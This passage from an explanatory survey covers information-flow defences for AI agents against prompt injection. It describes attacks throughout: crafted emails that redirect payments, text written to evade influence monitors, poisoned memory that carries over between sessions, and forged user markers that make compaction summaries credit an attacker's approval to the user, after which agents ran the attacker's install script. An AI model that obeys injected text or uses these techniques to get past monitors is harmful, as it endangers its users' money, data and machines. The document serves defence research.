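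The remaining choice is the score below which Sightline drops a slot. Xu and colleagues take labelled calls from *n* groups of related software projects and pick one used slot at random from each group. For a target miss rate α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest of these scores, where

*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋.

With 999 groups and α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth smallest score. If a new project is like a random draw from the same population, Sightline misses a used slot in it with probability at most 1%. This bound is an average over calls, so the miss rate for a particular kind of call can be higher.

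On four models and more than 2,000 unfamiliar groups of projects, Sightline missed about 1% of used slots and dropped 44% to 66% of unused ones. At the same setting, the best competing method dropped 22% to 38% of unused slots. Three language models supplied the reference labels, but Xu and colleagues also planted unique values in some prompts, and Sightline reported all 476 that appeared in an output.

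In another test, on a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo with a target miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels. A policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls. This is encouraging, but with only 34 calls, a true failure rate of 8% would be compatible with the result even if the calls were independent.

### Auditing the record with NeuroTaint

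*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs after it has finished. It needs the tool calls with their results, the agent's written reasoning, and a list of untrusted sources and consequential tools. For each consequential call, it first searches the arguments for text from a source, including paraphrases. If it finds none, it gives a language model the real history and a version in which the source's text is replaced by something neutral, such as "No relevant information found." It then prompts the model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call with the altered history. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports the path from the source to the call.

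NeuroTaint can detect that a text influenced an action even when none of that text appears in the action, for example when a false policy notice makes an agent forward an ordinary customer message to an attacker. It also saves the labels of stored notes, so it can trace an action to a document the agent read days earlier.

Cai and colleagues report a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935 on their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a real influence. That works out to 13 missed influences and 16 false alarms. NeuroTaint offers no guarantee, because the model that answers the question only predicts what the agent would have done, and its stated confidence is uncalibrated. An audit after the event can't reverse a payment, but it can help an organisation find what led to it.

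### How a missed influence clears an action

Suppose Dana gives the supplier's address in the request, and the stranger's email poses as the supplier and announces a new one. The model has to choose between the two addresses. In an example adapted from one of Xu and colleagues' proofs, let the probability that it chooses the new address be

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10*u*)),

where *u* = 1 for the email as written and *u* = −1 if the announcement is missing. With the email as written, *P* is 0.99995. The effect of a small change in *u* on log *P* is

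10 × (1 − *P*) ≈ 0.00045.

A monitor that ignores effects below 0.01 would therefore drop the email's label. But *P* would be 0.00005 without the announcement, so the email almost completely determined the address. The effect is small only because the model is so confident that a slight change makes no difference.

The monitor now treats the address as trusted. If passing either of the standard checks is enough, the trusted-action check lets the message through, and Dana's free hour goes to the attacker. Other tests would give different results:

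| Test | What happens | Email's label |
|---|---|---|
| Change the email slightly | The choice of address hardly changes | Dropped, wrongly |
| Remove the email | The model chooses the old address | Kept |
| Remove one of two emails with the same announcement | The model still chooses the new address | Dropped, wrongly |
| Hide all untrusted text and generate again | The model writes to the old address | Not needed |

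Xu and colleagues confirmed both weaknesses in experiments. On the models' most confident outputs, GIF was 19 to 34 percentage points worse than Sightline at telling used slots from unused ones. When they added two extra copies of a value to a prompt, a test that removed one copy did little better than chance on some models. NeuroTaint neutralises sources one at a time, so if two emails would each have been enough to cause the call, it could miss both. Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it removes everything with the same untrusted label together.

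### Attackers who know the estimator

An attacker who knows how Sightline works can look for the cases it misses. Its 1% figure applies only to calls that resemble the calibration data, and an email written to defeat Sightline does not resemble that data. Xu and colleagues prove that a model can give almost no attention to a slot that decides the output. They found no such case among 11,746 used slots on Qwen3-8B, but nobody had designed those slots to evade detection, and none of their reported tests includes an attacker who targets the estimator.

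Making the model confident is enough to help an attacker. In a test with the overall miss rate set to 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of used slots in the most confident fifth of outputs, and GIF missed 27.4%. In a later test with a 1% target, setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence brought Sightline's miss rate back under the target. Because small substitute models work well, attackers can also download the same model and test emails on it before sending one.

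Fooling the estimator achieves much less when the method regenerates the output. If a hostile email causes RTBAS's screener to mark it as irrelevant, the program hides the email, which removes the attack. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still use distracting text to prevent the system from ever finding a less restrictive label, which leaves the agent as restricted as it would be under a session-wide label.

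These methods can also leak a little through the choice of label, because the estimator reads the whole context. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply to an outsider with Dana's private calendar in its context. If the draft would be much the same without the calendar, the program regenerates the reply without it and sends that version. If the draft mentions an appointment, the label stays secret and the permitted-flow check blocks the draft. The outsider can then infer from the lack of a reply that Dana is busy, even though the calendar did not affect the wording of any reply that was sent.

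### Influence through the agent's own messages

An agent often writes something down after reading a document and later acts on what it wrote. Dana's assistant might read an email, note "the supplier's new address is…", and use the note three steps later. The email may then have no direct influence on the action, because the note contains all the information the action requires.

Regenerating is safe here only if the note is labeled correctly. Siddiqui and colleagues treat the model's earlier outputs as documents with their own labels, so a note labeled untrusted is removed along with the email. But if the note was mistakenly labeled trusted earlier, it stays in the reduced context and the model reproduces the attacker's address. RTBAS prevents this by giving each new message the label of the regions that the model could draw on. However, its printed algorithm seems to contain an error. When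 the agent replies to the user, the algorithm passes the model the full history instead of the redacted version declared as the function's input. An implementation that copied that line could store hostile text under a trusted label.

GIF would give the email a low score at the later step because it holds all other text fixed, including the note. NeuroTaint's question has a similar weakness because it replaces the email but keeps the rest of the history. The model may reasonably answer that an agent with that note would still have used the new address.

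Sightline analyses one call at a time and leaves it to other software to combine the results. Small miss rates can then add up. If hostile content passes through 50 model calls in turn, and each call independently has a 1% chance of losing its label, the chance of losing it somewhere is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

A later call might restore the label by drawing on the original email again, but it won't if the agent works only from its notes.

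## Reading risky content in an isolated context

If a stranger's email never enters the assistant's main context, nobody has to estimate how much it influenced a later action. The assistant can read the email in an isolated branch, a temporary separate context that handles risky content and returns only a limited result. The program then discards the contaminated branch, and the main context stays clean unless the result carries the contamination back.

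Hostile text in the main context has another chance to influence the agent at every model call. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates for an unprotected agent in AgentDojo, grouped by when the hostile text arrived. In tasks of four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time if the text arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and 0% with the fourth. In tasks of three calls, the rates were 40.3%, 35.0% and 0%. The groups presumably contain different tasks, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

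AgentSys assigns each tool call to a worker agent with its own context, and ordinary code passes back only values that match a declared format. The attack success rate was 2.19% with this separation alone, and 0.78% on AgentDojo with a validator and a sanitizer added. Without attacks, the protected agent completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for the unprotected one.

These percentages depend on the attacks in the benchmark. Several other designs have proofs about what can cross from one context to another. The oldest is part of LIO, the Haskell library with a floating label.

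### Compartments in LIO

Stefan and colleagues use their website for conference papers to explain LIO's `toLabeled` operation. When an author sends in a new abstract, the program merges it into the stored paper. The merge requires opening the paper, which raises the program's label and makes later writes to less restricted places fail. These failures are needless, because no information about the paper passes from the merge to the rest of the program.

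With `toLabeled`, the merge runs in a compartment. The programmer supplies an upper limit ℓ and a piece of program *t*. If the program's current label is *c*, LIO does the following:

1. It checks that *c* ⊑ ℓ and that ℓ is within the program's clearance.
2. It runs *t*, whose reads may raise the label to some *c*′.
3. It checks that *c*′ ⊑ ℓ.
4. It sets the label back to *c* and returns the result sealed under ℓ.

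The outer program can store or pass on the sealed result without opening it. If it opens the result, the program's own label becomes *c* ⊔ ℓ.

When *t* reads something above the limit, LIO seals an error in place of the result, and the outer program gets the error only when it opens the seal. If LIO reported the error to the outer program immediately, a malicious *t* could leak a secret by exceeding the limit only when that secret is true.

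The limit has to be fixed in advance for a similar reason. Suppose LIO sealed the result under *c*′, the label that *t* ended with. A compartment could open a secret yes-or-no value and raise its label to "top secret" only if the answer was yes. The label on the sealed result would then reveal the answer to the outer program, even if the program never opened the result. An early version of LIO did use *c*′, and prevented this leak by raising the program's label whenever it inspected a label. Stefan and colleagues found it more useful to let programs inspect labels freely. Agent developers face the same choice. If a branch opens the legal file only when an employee is under investigation, a label that records which files the branch read reveals the investigation.

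LIO's noninterference theorem covers programs that use compartments. If two states of a program differ only in data that an observer is not allowed to see, and the program takes a step from each, then the resulting states also differ only in such data. The theorem does not apply if the program can take the step from only one of the states. A compartment that runs forever when a secret is true, and finishes otherwise, therefore still reveals the secret to the program waiting for it. A later version of LIO prevents this leak by running each compartment in its own thread.

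### Forking a conversation

LLMbda, the small programming language for agents, applies the same idea to a conversation with a model. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) define an operation called `fork`. It saves the conversation and its label, runs some code that may continue the conversation, restores the saved version, and returns the code's result with a label of its own.

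In one example, a program gives the model detailed instructions for extracting postcodes and then forks the conversation three times, once for each address. Each fork contains the instructions and only one address. If one address contained an injected instruction, the model would not see it while working on the other two.

A fork also copies any secrets in the conversation, so a hijacked model could put them in its answer. The answer therefore carries the forked conversation's label. Alternatively, the helper function `quarantine` forks the conversation and empties the copy before sending the prompt. The model then has no earlier secrets to reveal, and the answer's label depends on the prompt alone.

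LLMbda's noninterference theorem, which concerns probabilities, comes down to one inequality. Take two inputs that differ only in data the observer may not see, and let μ(*r*) and ν(*r*) be the probabilities that the observer sees result *r*. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the program may never finish. The theorem guarantees that

Σ max(μ(*r*), ν(*r*)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all results the observer can distinguish. For instance, an agent might answer yes with probability 0.5 and no with probability 0.3 on one input, and 0.6 and 0.2 on the other. The sum is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, which the theorem allows. If the agent always finished and its probability of answering yes rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the sum would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which the theorem rules out. In general, the statistical distance between the two distributions is at most the average of the two probabilities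 of not finishing.

### Subagents that can use tools

The quarantined models in CaMeL and FIDES have no tools, so they can't follow a link or look something up. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) removes this restriction. In its system, ELBA, a model writes Haskell programs, which ELBA runs only if they pass the type checker. A program may call a function that starts a subagent, which writes programs under the same rules or stricter ones.

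ELBA uses LIO without modification, so an agent can wrap a subagent call in `toLabeled`. The subagent's label rises as it reads, and LIO blocks only the tool calls that the new label forbids. For example, an agent may need to send a direct message whose wording depends on untrusted text. A subagent reads the text and writes the message, which comes back sealed. The outer agent passes the sealed message to the tool `sendDM`, which checks the recipient and the message's label before sending it. Because the outer agent never reads the message, its own label doesn't change.

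Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the host language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds for programs that call agents. In the proof, they replace each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the types of the code that comes back, and runs it. That function is a well-typed program, so the original guarantee covers it. Subagents may start further subagents, so they use induction on how deep the calls can go.

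The theorem only transfers guarantees that the underlying system already provides. An agent built on LIO gets LIO's protection along with its gaps, and the theorem doesn't fix a badly written policy for `sendDM`. The proof also treats the model as a fixed function, without the randomness that Garby and colleagues handle. But it covers the retry loop, which CaMeL leaves untracked, and the rest of the surrounding program, as long as developers write them in the same language.

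Zhou and colleagues tested four models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL completed 13 to 17. Every planted attack failed on both systems, even without policies, so the ordinary benchmark couldn't show whether the isolation worked.

Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a subagent that always obeys the attacker. Whenever a subagent's input contained the marker that AgentDojo's attacks use, they removed the subagent's real task and left only the input as its prompt. With policies off, between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies on, none succeeded in 735 runs per model. That result came after they reviewed 29 runs in which the benchmark had counted opening a fixed web address as an attack. This is stronger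 evidence than a low attack rate on a model that resists attacks, because it doesn't rely on the model refusing anything. However, the protection reduced completed tasks from 67–76% to 40–48%, and in the ordinary tests ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because its subagents make extra model calls.

### Branches that inherit the parent's label

APPA, the monitor designed by Kravchenko and colleagues, lets an ordinary agent start a branch whenever it needs one. The branch, or child, starts with the parent's label and a copy of the parent's transcript up to that point.

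Starting the child with a clean label would create a leak. Suppose Dana's assistant reads her private calendar and then starts a child to read the stranger's email. The child's copy of the transcript includes the calendar. If the child's label allowed anyone to read its context, the permitted-flow check would let it send Dana's appointments to the supplier. The inherited label allows only Dana to read the context, so the monitor blocks the message.

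Starting the child with an empty transcript would keep the calendar out of its context, but the parent would still write the child's instructions. Because the parent has read the calendar, a session-wide label would apply the calendar's restrictions to those instructions too. It would not apply them to a question that Dana or a developer wrote in advance.

A child can end in three ways:

- **The program abandons it.** The parent's label stays exactly as it was.
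- **It returns a labelled value *v*.** If *L* is the parent's label and ℓ is the label of *v*, the parent's label becomes *L* ⊔ ℓ. If this is stricter than *L*, the parent must accept the change before it receives the value.
- **It returns a value that registered code has cleaned or checked.** The code may remove sensitive details, or it may check the value against a schema, a fixed description of the permitted answers. The deployment's policy decides which label the value gets.

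Kravchenko and colleagues prove that nothing the child reads changes the parent's label before the child returns something, and that approvals don't carry over between parent and child.

In terms of fluents, each context has its own *untrusted* and *secret*. The child starts with the parent's values, and its reads affect only its own. Returning a labelled value then joins the list of events that can contaminate the parent:

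| Event | Parent: *untrusted* | Parent: *secret* | Child: *untrusted* | Child: *secret* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent reads Dana's calendar | false | true | | |
| The parent starts a child | false | true | false | true |
| The child reads the stranger's email | false | true | true | true |
| *Either* the child returns a free-text summary | true | true | | |
| *Or* it returns a category that the policy treats as trusted | false | true | | |

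Dana's assistant can't write to the supplier after receiving the free-text summary, but it can after receiving the category, in a deployment where passing either standard check is enough. LIO is more flexible with the free-text summary, because an LIO program could hold it sealed and show it to Dana without opening it. In APPA, the value enters the parent's transcript and takes effect immediately.

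Kravchenko and colleagues illustrate the schema with a support agent that reads a public issue tracker and updates internal databases. If the agent opened an issue directly, its context would become untrusted and the monitor would block the database updates. Instead, the agent starts a child with a schema for three fields: a ticket number, a severity level and a component, with the last two chosen from fixed lists. The child fetches the page and fills in the fields. The monitor checks their format, discards the child's transcript, and gives the fields to the parent. The parent's label doesn't change, so the agent can still update the databases.

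### What a schema limits

A schema limits how much information the author of a page can pass to the parent. If the child returns *k* values and the *i*th has *n*ᵢ possible settings, the total is at most

log₂ *n*₁ + log₂ *n*₂ + … + log₂ *n*ₖ bits.

| Returned data | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One Boolean | 2 | 1 |
| One choice among 8 | 8 | 3 |
| A whole number from 0 to 999,999 | 1,000,000 | about 20 |
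| Twenty choices among 8 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 60 |

If ticket numbers have up to six digits and there are four severity levels and eight components, the issue tracker's schema allows about 25 bits per return. Even a choice among eight options, made twenty times, carries 60 bits, which is more than enough to leak a random eight-character password. As with the types in FIDES, a limit on each return doesn't limit how much a whole session can leak unless the monitor keeps a running total across all the children.

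APPA's schemas allow Booleans, bounded numbers, choices from closed lists, and bounded collections of these, but not free text or unbounded numbers. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a similar design that lets a quarantined agent return any integer. A 97-digit integer can encode a 40-character sentence. A model is unlikely to decode such a number and obey the sentence, but a hijacked child agent could use one to pass on a secret.

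A subagent's failure can also give the main agent information. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, gives an example in which a subagent without tools or network access reads a bug report and returns one of three fixed words. The report can then pass at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to the main agent per call, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing. If the main agent can also see that the subagent failed, there are four possible outcomes and the limit rises to 2 bits. The isolation is useless if the main agent also fetches the report.

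*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a browsing agent that can't see the parts of a page that outsiders wrote. It asks a quarantined model about them and gets answers in specified data types. For answers that don't fit a schema, such as the gist of a product review, the quarantined model in the tested version could return free text only after the user had approved it.

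These limits don't guarantee that an answer is true. A hostile issue can make the child report a trivial fault as critical, or give another customer's ticket number so that the agent updates the wrong record, and both answers would match the schema. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore leave the returned value untrusted unless the deployment's policy explicitly raises its trust level. Similarly, if a child reads a confidential file and returns one word from a list, that word may still reveal confidential information, and only the policy can allow more people to read the word.

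A developer can reduce the damage by removing dangerous options. In one group of APPA's tests, the agent could classify an email only as "normal" or "spam", so an email's text couldn't trick it into choosing "important", but it also couldn't mark emails that really were important. In another group, answers that had passed a schema check received an intermediate trust level. The agent could show them to the user but not save them to its memory, which required full trust.

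### Effects that outlast the branch

Discarding a child, like a reset, doesn't undo what has already been done. In APPA, the parent and all its children therefore share one log of completed effects, although each has its own label. A rule against sending an announcement twice still applies if a discarded child sent it the first time. This works only if the tool reports correctly. If an email goes out but the connection fails before the tool confirms it, the log omits the email and the agent may send it again.

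The shared log can also help the parent. In one of APPA's test scenarios, the agent has to review a confidential personnel file, record that the review is complete, and send a general notice to all staff. It may send the notice only after the review. A child can read the file and record the review, which adds the completed review to the log. The parent can then send the notice, because the log shows that the review took place and the parent's context contains none of the file.

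Garby and colleagues have their agent write a program and test it on an artificial copy of the world, where mistakes have no consequences and all the data is trusted. The agent runs the program on real accounts only once it works in the copy. This avoids the repeated payments and contamination that a series of failed attempts on real accounts could cause.

### How well APPA's branches work

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used AgentThreatBench, a published set of 24 tasks about poisoned memory, hijacked agents and stolen data, for 3,600 episodes. The other 3,000 used Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios they wrote. In half the episodes, an added prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions in the material it read.

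They didn't use AgentDojo, partly because none of its attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, even without any protection. AgentDojo's tasks also tend to end soon after the agent reads the untrusted text, leaving no later action to benefit from a clean context.

The table gives the range across the three models and both kinds of prompt. Kravchenko and colleagues built the two FIDES versions with Microsoft's agent software. One tracks labels and checks tool calls, and the other also hides values from the planner and uses a quarantined model.

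| System | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks succeeded | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 64–77% | 0% | 87–91% | 0% |
| Unprotected agent (AgentThreatBench) or APPA with an open policy (Bench-Corp) | 83–98% | 12–67% | 88–93% | 30–38% |
| FIDES, labels and checks | 56–74% | 0–31% | 36–45% | 26–35% |
| FIDES, with hiding and quarantine | 24–74% | 0–25% | 36–46% | 27–35% |

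The comparison with FIDES is limited. The FIDES policies had no rules for several things that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients, the order of steps, and actions that may happen only once, so FIDES could have done better with different policies. Bench-Corp was also designed to exercise APPA's features.

No attack succeeded in APPA's 1,320 episodes, but these were repeated runs of only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence about new situations than 1,320 different tasks would be. On AgentThreatBench, APPA also completed noticeably fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, partly because of the scoring. In three of the memory tasks, the agent usually gave a correct answer in the form its schema allowed, but the scorer checked for an exact phrase. These three tasks account for 14 or 15 of the 21 to 33 memory-task failures for each combination of model and prompt.

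Kravchenko and colleagues then removed one feature at a time from APPA on Bench-Corp, using only GPT-5.6 Luna. The complete system finished 88.0% of tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without remedy plans, which are the monitor's suggestions for making a blocked call acceptable. No attack succeeded in any version. Branches were therefore important for finishing tasks, but many tasks also needed an approval, a preliminary step or some other remedy. The two losses can't be added because the features often work in combination.

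### Label creep across several agents

A company could take isolation further by giving permanent agents separate jobs, each with its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this arrangement, without running a language model, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* to study how far it limits label creep. Each simulated task was a random network of tool calls, some of which needed the output of others, and the program gave each call to one agent. Certain calls introduced a "high-sensitivity" label, and an agent that received labelled material kept the label for the rest of the task.

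They measured the loss of usefulness as

loss = (calls that introduce the high label or run under it) / (all calls).

They also calculated the excess loss, which is the loss minus the loss the same task would have if every agent could talk directly to exactly the agents it needed. For example, if 8 of 20 calls ran under the high label and 7 would have done so in that arrangement, the loss would be 40% and the excess loss 5 percentage points.

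The main experiments used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, spread over five agents. The agents were connected in a ring, a star, a hierarchy, a full mesh in which every agent could contact every other, or one of five random networks. Across these nine arrangements, loss fell as the share of possible connections increased, with a rank correlation of −0.96, because material contaminates each agent it passes through. In a star, a payroll agent can send figures to a report writer only through the central coordinator, which then carries the payroll label and can spread it to every agent it contacts afterwards. In a mesh, the payroll agent sends the figures directly to the report writer. With four sensitive calls per task, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring.

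Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each context held less. But every connection needs monitoring, and a full mesh has 10 connections with five agents and 190 with twenty. A sparser random network came close to the mesh's performance with about 70% fewer connections.

Grouping the sensitive tools helped in every arrangement. If one agent handles both payroll and bank accounts, other agents are less likely to pick up the label. But grouping increased the excess loss in the less connected networks, because it improved the ideal arrangement more than the real ones.

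The loss measure tracks how far labels spread. It doesn't count failed tasks, because a call that runs under a high-sensitivity label may still be permitted, for example if it writes to a file that only authorised staff can read. Real agents also choose their own calls and could plan around a restriction. But Gregory and colleagues found a substantial loss even in the ideal arrangement. When one step needs the sensitive output of another, that output must keep its label, however the agents are connected. Reducing the loss further would require declassification, an authorised decision to let more people read the data.

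## What a reset clears and what a summary carries over

After an isolated branch returns its result, the program discards the branch's context and the contamination in it. A program can also discard the main context, as it does at step 4 of Dana's example. But few agents start again with nothing. They usually keep their files and saved notes, and when the context fills up, many begin a new one with a summary of the old.

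### The condition for a valid reset

A reset ends contamination only if everything derived from the old context keeps its label when it enters the new one. If Dana's assistant keeps the stranger's email in a variable that the model can't see, the new context starts clean and becomes untrusted only if the program shows the email to the model.

LLMbda, the small programming language for agents, has an operation called `clear` that follows this rule. It replaces the conversation with an empty one and leaves the program's variables and their labels unchanged. The empty conversation gets the label of whatever influenced the program's decision to clear it. If the program clears the conversation unconditionally, the empty conversation gets the least restrictive label.

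An empty conversation needs a label because the fact that it is empty can reveal information. Suppose a program clears the conversation only if Dana's private calendar shows that she is away on Thursday. The model's next answer will probably depend on whether it still has the earlier messages, so someone who reads that answer might learn whether Dana is away. LLMbda therefore labels the empty conversation secret. If the conversation was public beforehand, LLMbda doesn't allow the program to clear it. Otherwise outsiders could see the conversation only if Dana was at home, so they could work out whether she was away.

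CaMeL's retry loop breaks the condition because it passes unlabeled error messages to the next attempt. Garby and colleagues wrote their own agent's loop inside LLMbda, where the label carries over from one attempt to the next.

### Why deleting the email is not enough

Developers can remove a single tool result and keep the rest of the conversation, but contamination can remain because the model may already have repeated what it read. If Dana's assistant has noted the supplier's new address from an email, deleting the email still leaves the assistant's note, with the address, in the history.

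The note is as untrusted as the email. A sound deletion would have to remove the email, everything the model wrote after it, and the results of all later tool calls, since the email may have influenced what the model looked up. This amounts to restoring the history to just before the model read the email. Dana's later messages could stay because they are trusted, but a message such as "yes, use that one" would no longer make sense.

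### What survives outside the context

An agent's storage survives even a complete reset. As examples, Zha and Wang list profile files, long-term memory, daily notes, scheduled tasks, workflow files, scripts, cached summaries, shared message logs and instruction files that the program loads at start-up. If an agent wrote any of these while its context was contaminated, the text can return in a later session.

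Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured how often this happens. They built 486 test cases about online shopping, travel and finance for an agent with a memory, files and tools. In each case, the agent first received an attacker's request, which it might save. The program then ended the session, discarded the conversation, kept the stored data, and gave the agent an ordinary request in a new session. The averages for five models were as follows:

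| Stage | Rate |
|---|---|
| The agent saved the attacker's content | 77.4% |
| Saved content entered the new context | 86.3% |
| Content in the new context changed what the agent said or did | 64.6% |
| The whole attack succeeded | 41.9% |

The middle two rates each count only the cases that passed the previous stage. Attacks using false facts succeeded from start to finish 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attacks that tried to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attacks on its preferences.

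The programs in these tests cleared the context correctly, but the stored text had no label marking it as *untrusted*. A monitor that kept this label with the text would have marked the next session's context *untrusted* when the agent loaded the file. The stored text may also paraphrase or summarize what the attacker wrote, so searching the files for the original wording is unreliable.

### Labelled storage in SPA

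SPA, which checks a complete plan before any tool runs, also has a way to keep results between requests. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme, and on Tuesday to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. SPA handles this as follows:

1. On Monday, the planner writes a plan that includes a short description of what each step is for and what its result will represent. No tool has run yet, so the invoice can't influence the description.
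2. After running the plan, SPA stores the invoice details, their label and the description separately.
3. On Tuesday, the planner sees the description and the format of the data, but not the details themselves. It writes a plan with a `retrieve` step followed by a payment.
4. SPA works out the labels for the whole plan. The retrieved account number has the label it had on Monday, which is untrusted. If the payment tool requires trusted arguments, SPA rejects the plan.

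An attacker's instruction in the invoice therefore never reaches Tuesday's planner, and the attacker's account number can't be treated as trusted just because a day has passed.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a modified version of it that split each of the 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. They used GPT-5.4 nano to write the plans.

| | AgentDojo | Multi-request version |
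|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without label checks | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed with label checks | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded without label checks | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded with label checks | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, mostly because SPA rejected plans that passed untrusted tool results to tools requiring trusted input. There was little room for them to improve security, since planning in advance had already stopped almost every attack. The remaining 0.2% attack success rate appears to come from two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

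The storage worked well. When an earlier request had stored something that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them. These rates fall to 80.1% and 73.4% if we include cases where the earlier request had stored nothing.

Girrens and Wang also showed the stored values to later planners, with the label checks off. Completion rose from 62.5% to 65.9%, so descriptions were nearly as useful to the planner as the values themselves. The attack rate rose only to 0.6%, which suggests that these attacks were a poor test of delayed injection, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge.

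### Why a summary keeps the label

Compaction looks like a reset because the old messages disappear and a much shorter context takes their place. But a model writes the summary with the old messages as its input. If the old context had the label *L*, then by the join the summary also has the label *L*. The new context contains the developer's instructions, which are trusted and public, and the summary, so its label is

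(trusted, public) ⊔ *L* = *L*.

The program resets the context and loads contaminated text in the same step, so the fluents *untrusted* and *secret* keep their values.

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for the loss of a restriction when a model summarises, paraphrases or translates a text. In the paper's example, a company has a confidential project called Titan. One model receives "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" and writes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project". Another shortens this to "Improved login security". A system that recognises sensitive material by its wording, such as a filter that searches for "Titan", would miss the last version, although it came from the confidential text.

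Wu and Gong prove that labels survive such rewording if the system attaches them to a text's sources and combines them by union. This can be too strict, because the label stays even if a rewrite has removed everything sensitive. They tested such a monitor on 200 scenarios involving several agents, 160 of them violations. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95, and it fell to 0.53 when the monitor stopped passing labels between agents. A monitor that flagged all 200 scenarios would score 0.89, so the 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds, but the drop shows how much the monitor relied on passing labels between agents.

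### Forged approvals in coding agents

Some coding agents lose the reliable record of who wrote each message before the summary is written. Dabirsiaghi (2026) examined nine coding agents in *Compaction Laundering*. Five (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) flatten the conversation into one string, with plain-text markers showing which lines came from the user and which from a tool. The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) send the summarising model a list of separate messages and store each sender in a field that the message text can't alter.

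In a flattened conversation, an attacker can forge a user message by putting the user's marker in front of a line on a web page. Dabirsiaghi planted a line in which the "user" had already approved an installation command from the attacker's site. He then ran each agent's summary prompt and message format with three models, producing 15 summaries per agent. A model judged whether each summary presented the approval as the user's.

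| Agents | Summaries that credited the approval to the user |
|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

Without the planted line, none of the summaries contained such an approval. The marker matters more than the words. In a separate test on pi, removing only the marker from the line cut the rate from 87% to 6%.

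The planted text could also survive in the other group. In nine further runs with Codex's prompt, every summary included the approval, but the model described it as something a document contained.

To test whether an agent would act on the forged approval, Dabirsiaghi gave pi's summaries to a simple GPT-5.6 Terra agent that could run commands without asking anyone. The table shows how often it ran the attacker's command.

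| Conversation before compaction | Forged approval | Real approval | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26,000 tokens | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 263,000 tokens | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The agent treated forged and real approvals alike, and was more cautious about both after the long conversation. Dabirsiaghi attributes the added caution to the approval being less prominent in a longer summary. Moving the forged line to the end of a long conversation raised the rate to 4 of 5, while repeating the line four times reduced the rate to zero. With five runs per setting, the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

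Compacting again doesn't remove planted text that survived the first summary. Dabirsiaghi compacted 54 conversations five times in a row, and in each conversation the planted text was present in all five summaries or in none. 67% of pi's summaries credited the text to the user in every round.

He also tested the real pi program, with a scripted user and GPT-5.6 Luna. The user asked for help with a failing test, and the agent fetched a setup guide from the attacker's site. It inspected the installation script and declined to run it. The user then compacted the conversation and asked what was next. The agent ran the script in 3 of 6 sessions in which the guide contained the forged line, and in none of the 5 comparable sessions without it. (In a sixth session without the line, the agent ran the script before compaction.)

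In one of the successful attacks, the summary still contained the agent's warnings that the script used an unencrypted connection, downloaded a program, and registered the machine with an outside service. But the summarising model had added that the user had now approved running it. In the matching session without the forged line, the summary included an instruction not to run the script until someone had verified it.

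An earlier refusal that survives compaction can protect the agent. Dabirsiaghi wrote conversations that included a thorough security review and a clear refusal, then added various forged messages. The agent executed the command in only 1 of 40 runs, although most summaries credited the forged approval to the user. The summarising model could check a forged security review against the tool results but had nothing to check a forged approval against.

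### Summaries in the user's place

Developers must also choose where the program puts the finished summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and in every one the program inserted the summary as a user message. Eight other products, including Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, are coded to do the same. An agent can therefore keep senders separate while summarising and still present the result as the user's words.

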